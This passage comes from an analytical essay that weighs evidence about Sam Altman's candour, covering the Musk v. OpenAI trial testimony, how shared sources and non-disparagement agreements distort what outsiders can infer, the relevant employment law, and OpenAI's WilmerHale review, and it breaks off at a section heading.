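Most of the witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier or more, after long public arguments about them. A list of complaints that Murati wrote on September 30, 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, avoids this problem. She apparently shared it with Altman. Field quotes her as writing that constant panic "generates chaos and churn". Murati also asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly because she didn't want to hear them from others.

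This list makes it much harder to argue that Murati invented her criticisms after leaving OpenAI, but it lends little support to her account of the safety review. The complaints Field reports are about shifting priorities and going behind a manager's back, and none is that Altman lied. Murati also testified that her criticism was "completely management related".

Press reports disagree about whom Murati accused of "creating chaos". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that it was Altman, but in Bloomberg's story on Altman's testimony, she says it about Musk. Her 2022 complaint fits the first version, and Musk had left OpenAI's board four years before she wrote it. Anyone who relied only on the Bloomberg report would have counted her words as evidence against Musk instead of Altman.

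Toner told largely the same story in a podcast interview two years before the jury heard her testimony. That is some evidence that she believes it, but it isn't independent corroboration. In the podcast she also accused Altman of lying to other directors to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he had discussed her possible departure with Altman and had at one point supported it, which confirms that Altman talked about removing her. Altman wasn't speaking to Toner in such conversations, so to establish that he lied in them, one of the directors he spoke to would have to say so.

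Zilis's testimony shows how a lawsuit can affect memory. At the trial she said she now recalled messages she had not remembered in her deposition, because she had since reviewed the documents many times. This is plausible, but a memory that returns only after the witness rereads a message adds no evidence beyond the message itself. Robertson and colleagues also noted that her answers often differed slightly from those in her deposition. Even so, a reporter from Local News Matters found her crisp and composed, while The Mendocino Voice described McCauley as seeming nervous and halting. The experiments on demeanour suggest that readers should disregard both descriptions.

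### What the witnesses stood to gain

All the main witnesses had interests that might have affected what they said.

| Witness | What they knew firsthand | Interests and ties |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | What Altman told him as chief scientist and director | Wanted Altman removed; runs a competitor; holds a large stake in OpenAI |
| Murati | What Altman and Kwon told her | Runs a competitor; supplied material for the memo, then backed Altman's return |
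| Toner | What Altman told the board | Left the board when Altman returned; he had discussed removing her |
| McCauley | What Altman told the board | Left the board when Altman returned |
| Zilis | What Altman told the board until 2023 | Works for Musk's company Neuralink; has four children with Musk; considered Altman a friend |

Sutskever and Murati now compete with OpenAI, which may affect how they tell the story. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, and both could benefit if customers, investors or researchers lost faith in Altman. But rivalry can't explain why they first made their accusations, because the memo and Murati's list of complaints both predate these companies.

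Sutskever also has a strong interest in OpenAI's success. At the trial he estimated his stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to Wang. He said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. It is hard to tell how this would affect his testimony. He might want to protect the company by protecting Altman, or he might think his shares would be worth more under someone else.

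Statements that hurt a witness are usually more credible than those that help, because people have less reason to invent them. Sutskever's admission that he had not checked his material, for example, embarrassed him and damaged the case he had made to the board. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. If she had simply wanted to harm OpenAI as a competitor, she would have had little reason to defend Altman's position as its head.

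Murati's conduct during the dismissal is harder to interpret. She had given Sutskever much of the material against Altman, and then her name came first on the letter demanding Altman's return. Toner testified that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow". A kinder explanation is that Murati thought Altman managed badly but never thought he should lose his job. Toner's criticism also suggests to outsiders that the witnesses had not agreed on a story beforehand, since they would probably not attack each other if they had.

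OpenAI's lawyers suggested that Toner had a different motive. Sutskever recalled that on the weekend after the dismissal the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He did not know which side had approached the other first. Eddy also asked about Toner's past association with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and, through it, with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Someone who finds this suspicious might discount Toner's opinion that OpenAI was better off without Altman, but it is no reason to doubt that she learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. A witness's interests generally matter much more for impressions than for facts that other people can check.

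In a more recent dispute, three employees dismissed by OpenAI said in October 2026 that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). Both sides have an interest in their own account, and both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule mainly against its critics. The three have a strong case if employees who broke the same rule but had not complained about safety kept their jobs.

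### Testimony about Musk

Musk's former colleagues criticised him at the same trial, and their testimony needs the same treatment. Altman said that Musk had at first demanded 90% of the shares in a proposed for-profit company. He said Musk had promised that he wanted control only in the company's early days, but would not sign a contract committing him to that. According to Altman, when Musk's co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Tech Brew reports that Altman also told the jury Musk had insisted on ranking the researchers and then taking "a chainsaw" to many of them.

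Altman was a defendant, so this testimony strongly served his interests. Brockman, another defendant, recalled Musk saying that people needed to know he was in charge. Sutskever, who was not being sued, gave a milder account, saying that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me." All three accounts suggest that Musk wanted control, which few people would dispute. Jurors also heard that Musk had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). None of this shows that Musk was dishonest, though a refusal to put a promise in writing is a reason not to rely on it.

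Zilis, an ally of Musk, gave more revealing evidence. After Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, she asked him whether she should "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or distance herself from the other founders. He told her to stay close. She had no obvious reason to invent an exchange that makes both of them look bad. OpenAI's founders knew she worked for Musk, so they might have expected some of what they told her to reach him. If they didn't, he was getting information from people who thought they were speaking in confidence. Zilis testified that she did not discuss OpenAI with him after she joined its board in 2020.

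Zilis also conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and Sutskever said there had never been one. Zilis's concession is more persuasive than the same statement from Altman would be, because it hurt Musk's case. OpenAI's lawyers then showed her documents indicating that Musk knew the company was creating a for-profit subsidiary, considered investing in it and said he was "supportive in spirit". This is hard to reconcile with his allegation that Altman and Brockman had turned to making money without his knowledge. Musk could answer that he had accepted a subsidiary but not the much larger deal with Microsoft in 2023, which he calls stealing a charity.

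Altman testified that Musk had "not come through on his promises", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). The main evidence of the shortfall came from Musk himself, who told the jury that he gave OpenAI about $38 million. Bloomberg notes that he had initially pledged $1 billion, so the size of the gap can be established without relying on Altman. Whether Musk broke a promise depends on the exact wording of the pledge and any conditions attached to it. A donor who gives less after losing a fight over control may have broken his word, or may have been entitled to stop.

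### Counting witnesses who share a source

Hairsine reports that Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said Altman was not trustworthy. The number means little until an outsider knows how each of them came to that view.

Suppose that five people accuse an invented leader of deceiving colleagues, and that each person's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the witnesses are independent, the ratios multiply:

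3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

This would raise a 20% probability of dishonesty to about 98%. Now suppose that four of the five are repeating what they heard from a single source. Together those four count as one witness, with a ratio of 3, and the fifth contributes another 3:

3 × 3 = 9

The probability then rises only to 69%. Five people give the same testimony in both cases, so the only way to tell the cases apart is to ask each of them how they know, as Eddy did with Sutskever.

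The witnesses against Altman fall somewhere between these two cases. Murati is the main source on how he treated his executives. Sutskever relied heavily on her and added a few experiences of his own, and the directors learned much of what they knew from the two of them. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. But Toner, McCauley and Zilis didn't need Murati to know what Altman told the board, because they were the people he was supposed to inform. They are still not fully independent of each other, since they discussed the same events at the same meetings. The testimony is therefore probably worth about two or three independent witnesses rather than seven.

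Two or three witnesses this senior are still significant. An honest chief executive can easily have one embittered former deputy, but it must be much less common for one to lose the trust of four of his board's six members, as Toner says Altman did, and for his chief technology officer, Murati, to testify that he was "not always" truthful with her. (*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports her answer.) So the testimony should make an outsider considerably more doubtful of Altman's candour, even if they count each repeated story only once.

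Lawyers also choose which witnesses to call. Musk's side had reason to look for people who distrusted Altman, and any large company has some. If one in twenty of an honest leader's colleagues came away feeling deceived, a leader who had worked with 200 people would have ten potential accusers. But the relevant pool is the people who worked as closely with Altman as the witnesses did. A chief executive has few senior deputies and directors, so selection can't explain away much of this testimony.

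Silence from former colleagues is harder to interpret. Some may have had no complaints, and others may not have wanted to harm a company whose shares they owned. Silence normally counts slightly in a leader's favour, but only if they were free to speak, and OpenAI's contracts forbade many former employees to criticise the company.

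## How non-disparagement agreements remove testimony

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company, even truthfully. It also made them promise to keep the agreement secret. Outsiders could see that few former employees complained about the company, but could not know that it had required their silence.

### How OpenAI's exit contracts worked

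OpenAI staff often received most of their pay as equity, which they earned, or "vested," over several years. Their onboarding paperwork said that anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose even their vested equity. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue, so few new employees had any reason to worry about it.

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, revealed on May 17, 2024 that the release OpenAI gave departing employees banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that merely acknowledging the agreement would break it. The ban also covered criticism based on public information. According to Whistleblower Network News, a former employee could have broken it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong,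 quotes another clause that made signatories liable for all damages the company might suffer from a breach.

OpenAI also gave people little time to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study the documents, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity."

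When one man refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat, telling him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future sales of the company's shares. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could usually sell their equity only when it arranged a sale, known as a tender offer. He would have kept equity worth a great deal on paper but had no way to sell it. OpenAI could have done this and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

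Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing. Piper reports that he said he'd had to give up what would probably have been a huge sum. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's equity. Both statements can be true, because he had good reason to think the company would carry out its threat. A company rarely has to act on a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it, so OpenAI could have applied heavy pressure without ever cancelling any equity.

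### What an outsider can infer from silence

Suppose five people saw a leader commit misconduct, and each has a 50% chance of speaking publicly about it. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so an outsider who hears nothing can be fairly sure that there was nothing to report. Now suppose a non-disparagement agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking to 5%. The chance that all five stay silent rises to 0.95^5, or about 77%, and an outsider can infer almost nothing from their silence.

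The table shows how much silence should reassure an outsider who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a leader is dishonest. It assumes that every dishonest leader has done something wrong that five people saw, and that nobody accuses an honest leader.

| Chance that each witness speaks | Chance that all five stay silent | Probability of dishonesty after hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 1% |
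| 20% | 33% | 8% |
| 5% | 77% | 16% |

The secrecy clause did more damage than the ban on criticism, because an outsider who doesn't know about a ban will probably use the top row of the table. He will think the leader is almost certainly honest when there is a 16% chance that the leader is not. An outsider who knows about the ban can use the bottom row and ignore the silence.

These figures also depend on the five deciding separately. Former colleagues who signed the same contract and got the same legal advice will tend to make the same choice, which makes it even more likely that all five stay silent.

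Non-disparagement agreements also change who speaks. Someone who risks millions of dollars to criticise a company is probably sincere, so a critic like Kokotajlo deserves more attention than an anonymous one. But the people willing to take that risk may be unusually rich or angry, and outsiders who hear only from them may misjudge what most former employees think.

### Whom OpenAI released

OpenAI first responded to Piper's article by saying it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. The next day, Altman apologised for the equity provision and said the company was changing its paperwork. Within a week, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Quartz that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual."

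In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the person who leaves. Senior people are the most likely to have one, because they have the bargaining power to ask for it, and they often know the most about a chief executive. In a reply to the LessWrong post, the journalist who had broken the story wrote that Sutskever's agreement was mutual and that those of Anthropic's leaders probably were too. If she is right about Anthropic, Amodei and other co-founders who left OpenAI may still be bound, and outsiders can't infer anything from what they haven't said about Altman.

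Non-disparagement agreements mostly stop people from volunteering what they know. They are much less effective against a court order to testify, which is one reason the sworn evidence about Altman is much fuller than anything his former colleagues had published.

It was hard to find out whom OpenAI had released. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was freeing "a majority of past employees". A LessWrong post published soon afterwards estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. It raised particular concern about former staff who now worked on AI policy or tested AI systems for governments, since they might be judging OpenAI while under a secret promise not to criticise it. The post invited anyone who was free to speak to say so, which would make the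 silence of the rest more informative.

One former employee explained in the replies why this might not work. OpenAI had released him by email from the ban on criticism but apparently not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so he didn't think he could announce his release. He had to write back and ask for permission.

The journalist thought that OpenAI had released nearly everyone whose agreement was not mutual. All of the half-dozen or so former employees she had spoken to before the change later told her they were free, and she had heard from nobody who wasn't. The post still called the silence of people in policy jobs alarming. Her view seems more likely to be right. Secretly keeping hundreds of people bound after promising to release them would have been very risky for OpenAI, and most people never announce that they are free to criticise a former employer. But outsiders without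 her contacts would have struggled to establish even this much.

### What the executives knew

In his apology, posted on May 18, Altman wrote of the provision for cancelling equity that "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, by then the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago." Kwon took the blame for the team not catching it sooner.

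Four days after the apology, Vox published documents that made both accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter telling people with vested equity that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep it. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. Altman's signature appeared three times on the incorporation papers, dated April 10, 2023, of the company that held employees' equity. Under those papers, former employees who did not sign a release would lose their vested equity. The papers also let OpenAI reduce the equity of anyone it dismissed to zero and decide who could take part in share sales. Business Insider and other outlets also reported Altman's signature, but they relied on Vox's documents.

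Altman's signature proves that he had the chance to read the papers, but chief executives sign many long legal documents on their lawyers' advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of chief executives who knew about such a clause would have signed the papers, as would 60% of those who didn't know. A signature would then be only about 1.6 times as likely from a chief executive who knew as from one who didn't. The ratio should be somewhat higher in this case, because the papers governed most of what OpenAI's staff expected to earn, and a chief executive might be expected to read such papers.

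Under the incorporation papers Altman signed, departing employees had to sign a release or lose their equity. The release, a separate document, contained a lifelong ban on criticism, so Altman could have read every page he signed without learning of the ban. But in his apology, he denied knowing about the threat to equity, which was in the incorporation papers.

Kwon's position is more awkward than Altman's because the letter he signed stated the threat in one plain sentence. But companies often reproduce an executive's signature on standard letters he has not read recently. Vox asked OpenAI whether Altman's statements contradicted the papers he had signed, and OpenAI did not answer that question.

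Emails could settle much of this. Lawyers presumably explained the 2023 papers to someone before Altman signed them, and the employees who asked for more time or hired lawyers must have caused some discussion inside the company. If Kwon's team found the clause around mid-April 2024, as his message suggests, a questioner could ask when he told Altman and whether OpenAI threatened any departing employee after that. Altman's denial is doubtful, but the published documents don't prove that he lied.

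In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, added his own declaration, in which he called Sam Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he was in them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*).

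According to Futurism's account of the declaration, Altman told an all-staff meeting that he hadn't known about the clause, just before Vox published the documents. If Markov heard this himself, he is a firsthand witness to the denial. But his belief that the denial was false rests on documents that anyone can read, so it adds little to them. Markov also inferred that Altman was probably lying about other things, including the company's charter, which Markov called "a smoke screen". That is a much bigger inference, because a leader might lie to avoid embarrassment and still sincerely believe in his company's mission.

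Markov works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. He is therefore unlikely to have spoken for financial gain. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he had said about Altman.

Of the twelve people behind the brief, only Markov submitted a declaration accusing Altman of dishonesty. The others, including Kokotajlo and Ngo, mainly objected to the company's direction. The Decoder reports their claim that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people worried about safety, some of whom turned down offers from Google or Anthropic. Employees recruited this way could confirm that firsthand.

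No court has ruled on Markov's accusation that Altman lied to his staff. The judge refused to accept the brief, saying that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI in May 2026, after the company's lawyers argued that Musk knew about its plans and sued too late.

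### Anthropic's agreements and other companies' terms

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda confirmed that he signed one when he left the company in mid-2022 after six months. He received cash for signing and had no equity that Anthropic could have threatened. Looking back, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing.

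Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, publicly accused Anthropic of using non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, replied in the summer of 2024 that it had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, which pay people when they leave, and in some contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

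McCandlish also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a lie, because the agreements he knew about had plainly forbidden people from mentioning them. A former employee said that his own had been explicit too, but thought McCandlish might not have known. McCandlish then wrote, in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. He added that Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

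This resembles the dispute over Altman's apology. In both cases an executive described his company's contracts in a way that made them sound better than they were, and may not have known what they contained. Treating Altman's statement as a lie and McCandlish's as a slip requires a reason other than liking Anthropic better. One difference is that documents with Altman's signature are public, while nobody has produced an agreement signed by McCandlish. Another is that Anthropic's staff had much less to lose by refusing, because they would have given up a cash payment rather than years of earnings.

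Anthropic later turned its correction into a policy, promising in its October 2024 safety framework that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause existed. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous version. Former employees who want to rely on this should still check their own agreements, because a company can amend a policy more easily than a signed contract.

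Meta has gone further than either company by enforcing its terms in public. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta took her to arbitration under her severance agreement, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. He was deciding whether she had probably broken a contract, so his order is not evidence of whether the book is true. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month.

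TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, could exclude current and former employees from share sales if it decided they had been dishonest towards the company or had broken its policies. OpenAI's incorporation papers include a similar power. Little is publicly known about the exit terms at Google DeepMind or the leading Chinese companies, so outsiders should not assume these companies' former employees are free to talk. Any of these companies could resolve the doubt by publishing its standard exit agreement.

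### What such contracts show about a leader

Ordinary non-disparagement clauses are common in American severance agreements, and many law firms include them in their standard templates. Employers have some respectable reasons to want them. A dismissed employee may give a one-sided account of why he lost his job, and the company may be unable to respond without revealing private information about his colleagues. The company may also think it reasonable to get a promise of goodwill in return for money it doesn't owe.

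An ordinary non-disparagement clause is very weak evidence about a leader's honesty. If 70% of dishonest leaders and 60% of honest ones run companies that use such clauses (all figures here are invented), finding one gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A clause that threatens pay already earned is much rarer. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual." If 10% of dishonest leaders and 2% of honest ones would knowingly approve one, the ratio is 5. But that ratio applies only to a leader who knew about the threat, and Altman denies that he did.

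The contracts are stronger evidence about the company than about any one person in it. OpenAI should surely have told new employees that keeping their pay would depend on lifelong silence. Telling them only about a general release was at least a misleading omission, whoever was responsible. Several executives had signed the documents, and for about five years none of them stopped the practice.

How a company corrects such a practice can also be evidence about its leaders' integrity. A leader who dropped the terms before anyone complained would deserve credit for giving up protection against embarrassing testimony. OpenAI changed its contracts only after press reports. Anthropic says it began removing its terms on June 1, two weeks after the OpenAI story broke, but it didn't announce this until Habryka challenged it.

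### Studies of secrecy agreements

A non-disclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal specified confidential information. After the #MeToo movement, California, Illinois and New Jersey passed laws that stopped companies from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. To study what happens when employers lose some of their power to silence workers, the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr examined reviews of employers on the website Glassdoor before and after these laws, using other states for comparison.

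After the laws took effect, workers posted more negative information and employers' ratings fell. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details about themselves. The gap between better- and worse-rated employers widened, which suggests that the agreements had been making bad employers look more like good ones.

This is good evidence that secrecy agreements suppress criticism, though it doesn't show how much they suppress it at an AI company. Workers in the states that passed such laws may have been becoming more outspoken anyway, and a comparison with other states can only partly correct for this. Glassdoor reviews are also anonymous, whereas someone who gives evidence about a chief executive usually can't stay anonymous for long, because few people witnessed the events. A contract might therefore deter that person more than it deters an ordinary reviewer.

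Contracts can affect people even when no court would enforce them. In 2020, Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara published a study of non-compete agreements, which forbid people to join a competitor. Workers who had signed one were less likely to change jobs even in states where courts won't enforce such agreements, and many cited the agreement as a reason for turning down offers. Non-disparagement clauses may work the same way, since few people who leave a company know which of their promises are legally binding.

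Former OpenAI staff disagreed about how much their non-disparagement agreements had affected them. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, had signed one. In a reply to the post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable criticism. But she thought signing it probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements. Jacob Hilton, who had also signed, suggested that some people had felt constrained and that others might never have noticed the clause. He also thought the post greatly overstated the scope of a separate clause on interfering with OpenAI's business relationships.

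### What the law allows

American law limits these contracts, but mostly protects people who talk about illegal conduct or working conditions. Since 2022, California Government Code section 12964.5 has required a non-disparagement clause in a separation agreement to state that the employee may still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, including any conduct he has reason to believe is unlawful. The employer must also tell him that he may consult a lawyer, and give him at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally meet that minimum, though it looks harsh.

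The main gap in the Californian law is that section 12964.5 protects a former employee only if he reasonably believes that the conduct he reveals was unlawful. A chief executive can lawfully do many things that outsiders would want to know about. For example, he might mislead his staff about how much computing power a safety team will get, or tell two colleagues different things about who is in charge.

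The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, took a broader view in its 2023 decision in *McLaren Macomb*. A Michigan hospital had offered severance pay to workers it was laying off if they agreed not to disparage the hospital or reveal the agreement's terms. The board ruled that merely offering such an agreement was unlawful, because it discouraged workers from discussing their working conditions. But the law behind the decision doesn't cover supervisors and managers, the people most likely to have dealt with a chief executive. A public warning about a dangerous AI model also may not count as discussing working conditions. And the board's members change with the presidency, so a later board can reverse the ruling.

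The third limit is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to hinder a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied it to both private and listed companies. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The rule allows people to tell the SEC that a company lied to its investors, but it gives them no right to tell the public or to report a safety problem unrelated to securities. Whistleblower statutes fill some of these gaps, but they also mainly protect reports to particular officials.

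Ordinary contract law may be a better defence. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people only the equity they had already earned. Barnes wrote that she had received legal advice that her whole agreement was probably unenforceable. But to prove this in court, she would have had to risk a lawsuit against a company with far more money.

### The "right to warn" letter and pressures that remain

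On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven had left OpenAI, four still worked there, and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The group complained that OpenAI had used "hardball tactics" to keep workers quiet, according to a New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

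The letter asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism about risks, and not to retaliate against such criticism by withholding vested pay. It also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. Its most ambitious request was that companies not punish people who publicly revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that companies have legitimate secrets and that staff should avoid releasing them unnecessarily.

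OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for employees. Google declined to comment. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had agreed to drop its standard ban on criticism, but its reply largely did not address the harder request, which concerned confidential information.

That request matters most to outsiders, because ending a ban on criticism doesn't free people to reveal what they saw. Barnes pointed out that confidentiality agreements already prohibit any criticism based on what someone observed inside a company. A former employee whom OpenAI has released from a non-disparagement agreement may say that he distrusts Altman, but he may still be unable to describe the meeting that caused his distrust. If so, he can offer only a general impression that nobody can check.

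Barnes also described pressures that aren't written into any contract. A company may become less keen to collaborate on research with someone who criticises it, enforce its confidentiality rules against them more strictly, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. Many researchers would rather be known as neutral experts than as campaigners. The industry is small, and someone who leaves one leading company will often want a job at another or depend on several for access.

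Unsold shares can also keep people quiet. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. But this was not a promise, and the incorporation papers gave the company discretion over who could sell. OpenAI is still private in December 2026, so its former staff still depend on sales it arranges. Former employees of Anthropic and SpaceX can sell on the stock market once any restrictions on early sales expire, and after that neither company can punish them by shutting them out of a sale. But anyone who keeps shares in one of these companies still has a financial reason not to damage it.

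OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements seem to have suppressed some testimony. The open letter came out within two weeks of the company releasing its former staff from them, and the brief followed less than a year later. Other events may also have prompted the criticism, including the resignations of Sutskever and Leike and the plan to restructure the company. The critics are also a small group, and four of the letter's seven named signatories also joined the brief. More than 500 former employees may have signed the agreements, and most have still said nothing in public. Now that the ban is gone, their silence is slightly stronger evidence in Altman's favour than it was in 2023, but many are still bound by confidentiality agreements or have shares or careers to protect.

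## Board investigations and documents disclosed in court

Even if a former employee can't speak freely, he may have written emails while he worked at the company, and those are often better evidence than his memory. Outsiders see such records mainly when a board hires a law firm to investigate and publishes the findings, or when an opponent in a lawsuit forces the company to hand them over. OpenAI has gone through both since it dismissed Altman in 2023. The public learned far more from the lawsuit, although the law firm had the company's full cooperation.

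### The WilmerHale review of Altman's dismissal

On December 8, 2023, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. By then, Altman had been back in charge for more than two weeks. OpenAI announced the results the following March, together with Altman's return to the board. The firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives.

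The public received only a short summary, which the committee released. Its main findings were:

- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to the dismissal.
- The old board's public statement "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons. These did not include concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors.
- The old board acted within its "broad discretion", but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns.
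- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

None of this settles whether Altman misled the directors. In their statement, they accused him of not being consistently candid. Even if that was their real reason for dismissing him, they could have been wrong.

The last finding is weaker than it sounds, because little short of a crime obliges a board to dismiss its chief executive. One who had repeatedly misled his directors might still pass that test. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, interpreted the review as finding that the board should not have fired Altman, which goes well beyond the summary's wording. She also noted that the summary gives no cause for the loss of trust, which is its main gap.

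The finding about safety is surprising, since Sutskever's memo had accused Altman of lying about a safety review. The finding and the memo can both be right if the directors cared more about whether Altman had told the truth than about whether that model was dangerous. But someone who read only the summary would not know about the accusation.

As an invented example, suppose a board that wanted to keep its chief executive would publish a summary like this one for 90% of honest leaders and 60% of dishonest ones. The likelihood ratio would be about 0.67, so the summary would lower a 20% probability of dishonesty to about 14%. A detailed report on each accusation could have changed that probability much more, in either direction.

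### Findings that nobody wrote down

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated Altman for The New Yorker. In an April 2026 interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said they had confirmed that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings and no written report, which fits this account. According to Farrow, the directors who had fired Altman demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving, and Altman had helped install the two directors who oversaw it.

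Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides those two directors had received the briefing. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow that this was a lie, though Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed. One unnamed source does not settle the matter, but Altman's answer is specific enough to check. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined the board when the review ended, and each could say whether and when she received the briefing.

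OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for avoiding a written report. An opponent in a lawsuit might obtain one, and publishing it could weaken the company's right to keep the underlying interviews confidential. Musk had first sued OpenAI, in a California state court, eight days before the summary appeared. A board with an honest chief executive could have avoided a written report for the same legal reasons. But a detailed report that cleared Altman would have been very valuable to him, and OpenAI gave up that benefit.

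Farrow contrasted the review with the reports on the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of pages. WilmerHale's predecessor firm worked on both. Enron's board set up a committee to investigate in October 2001, and the committee finished a report of about 200 pages the following February. It found that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had made at least $30 million from partnerships that did business with Enron. It also identified former employees who had refused to answer most questions, and criticised the board's oversight.

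The Enron committee published findings that other people could test, while OpenAI's committee published almost none. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Enron had much less to protect. It was bankrupt when the report came out, and prosecutors were already investigating it.

Anyone deciding how much weight to give a board's investigation should check four things:

- Did the investigators have to decide whether the leader told the truth? WilmerHale examined the dismissal and the management problems behind it. A review like that can conclude that a board was entitled to act without deciding whether its accusations were correct.
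- Who appointed them? Directors who owe their seats to the leader, or who have just publicly backed him, will find it harder to accept bad news. Enron's committee had a chairman who joined the board to lead the inquiry, though another member had been a director when the board approved the partnerships.
- Could witnesses speak safely? A company's lawyers normally warn employees that the company controls the confidentiality of the interview and may reveal what they say. OpenAI's employees were discussing a man who was once again their boss, at a time when its exit contracts still threatened their equity.
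- Is there a written report, and can outsiders read it? A later director or regulator can compare a written finding with new evidence, but an oral briefing survives mainly in the memories of the people who heard it.

### How a lawsuit forces documents out

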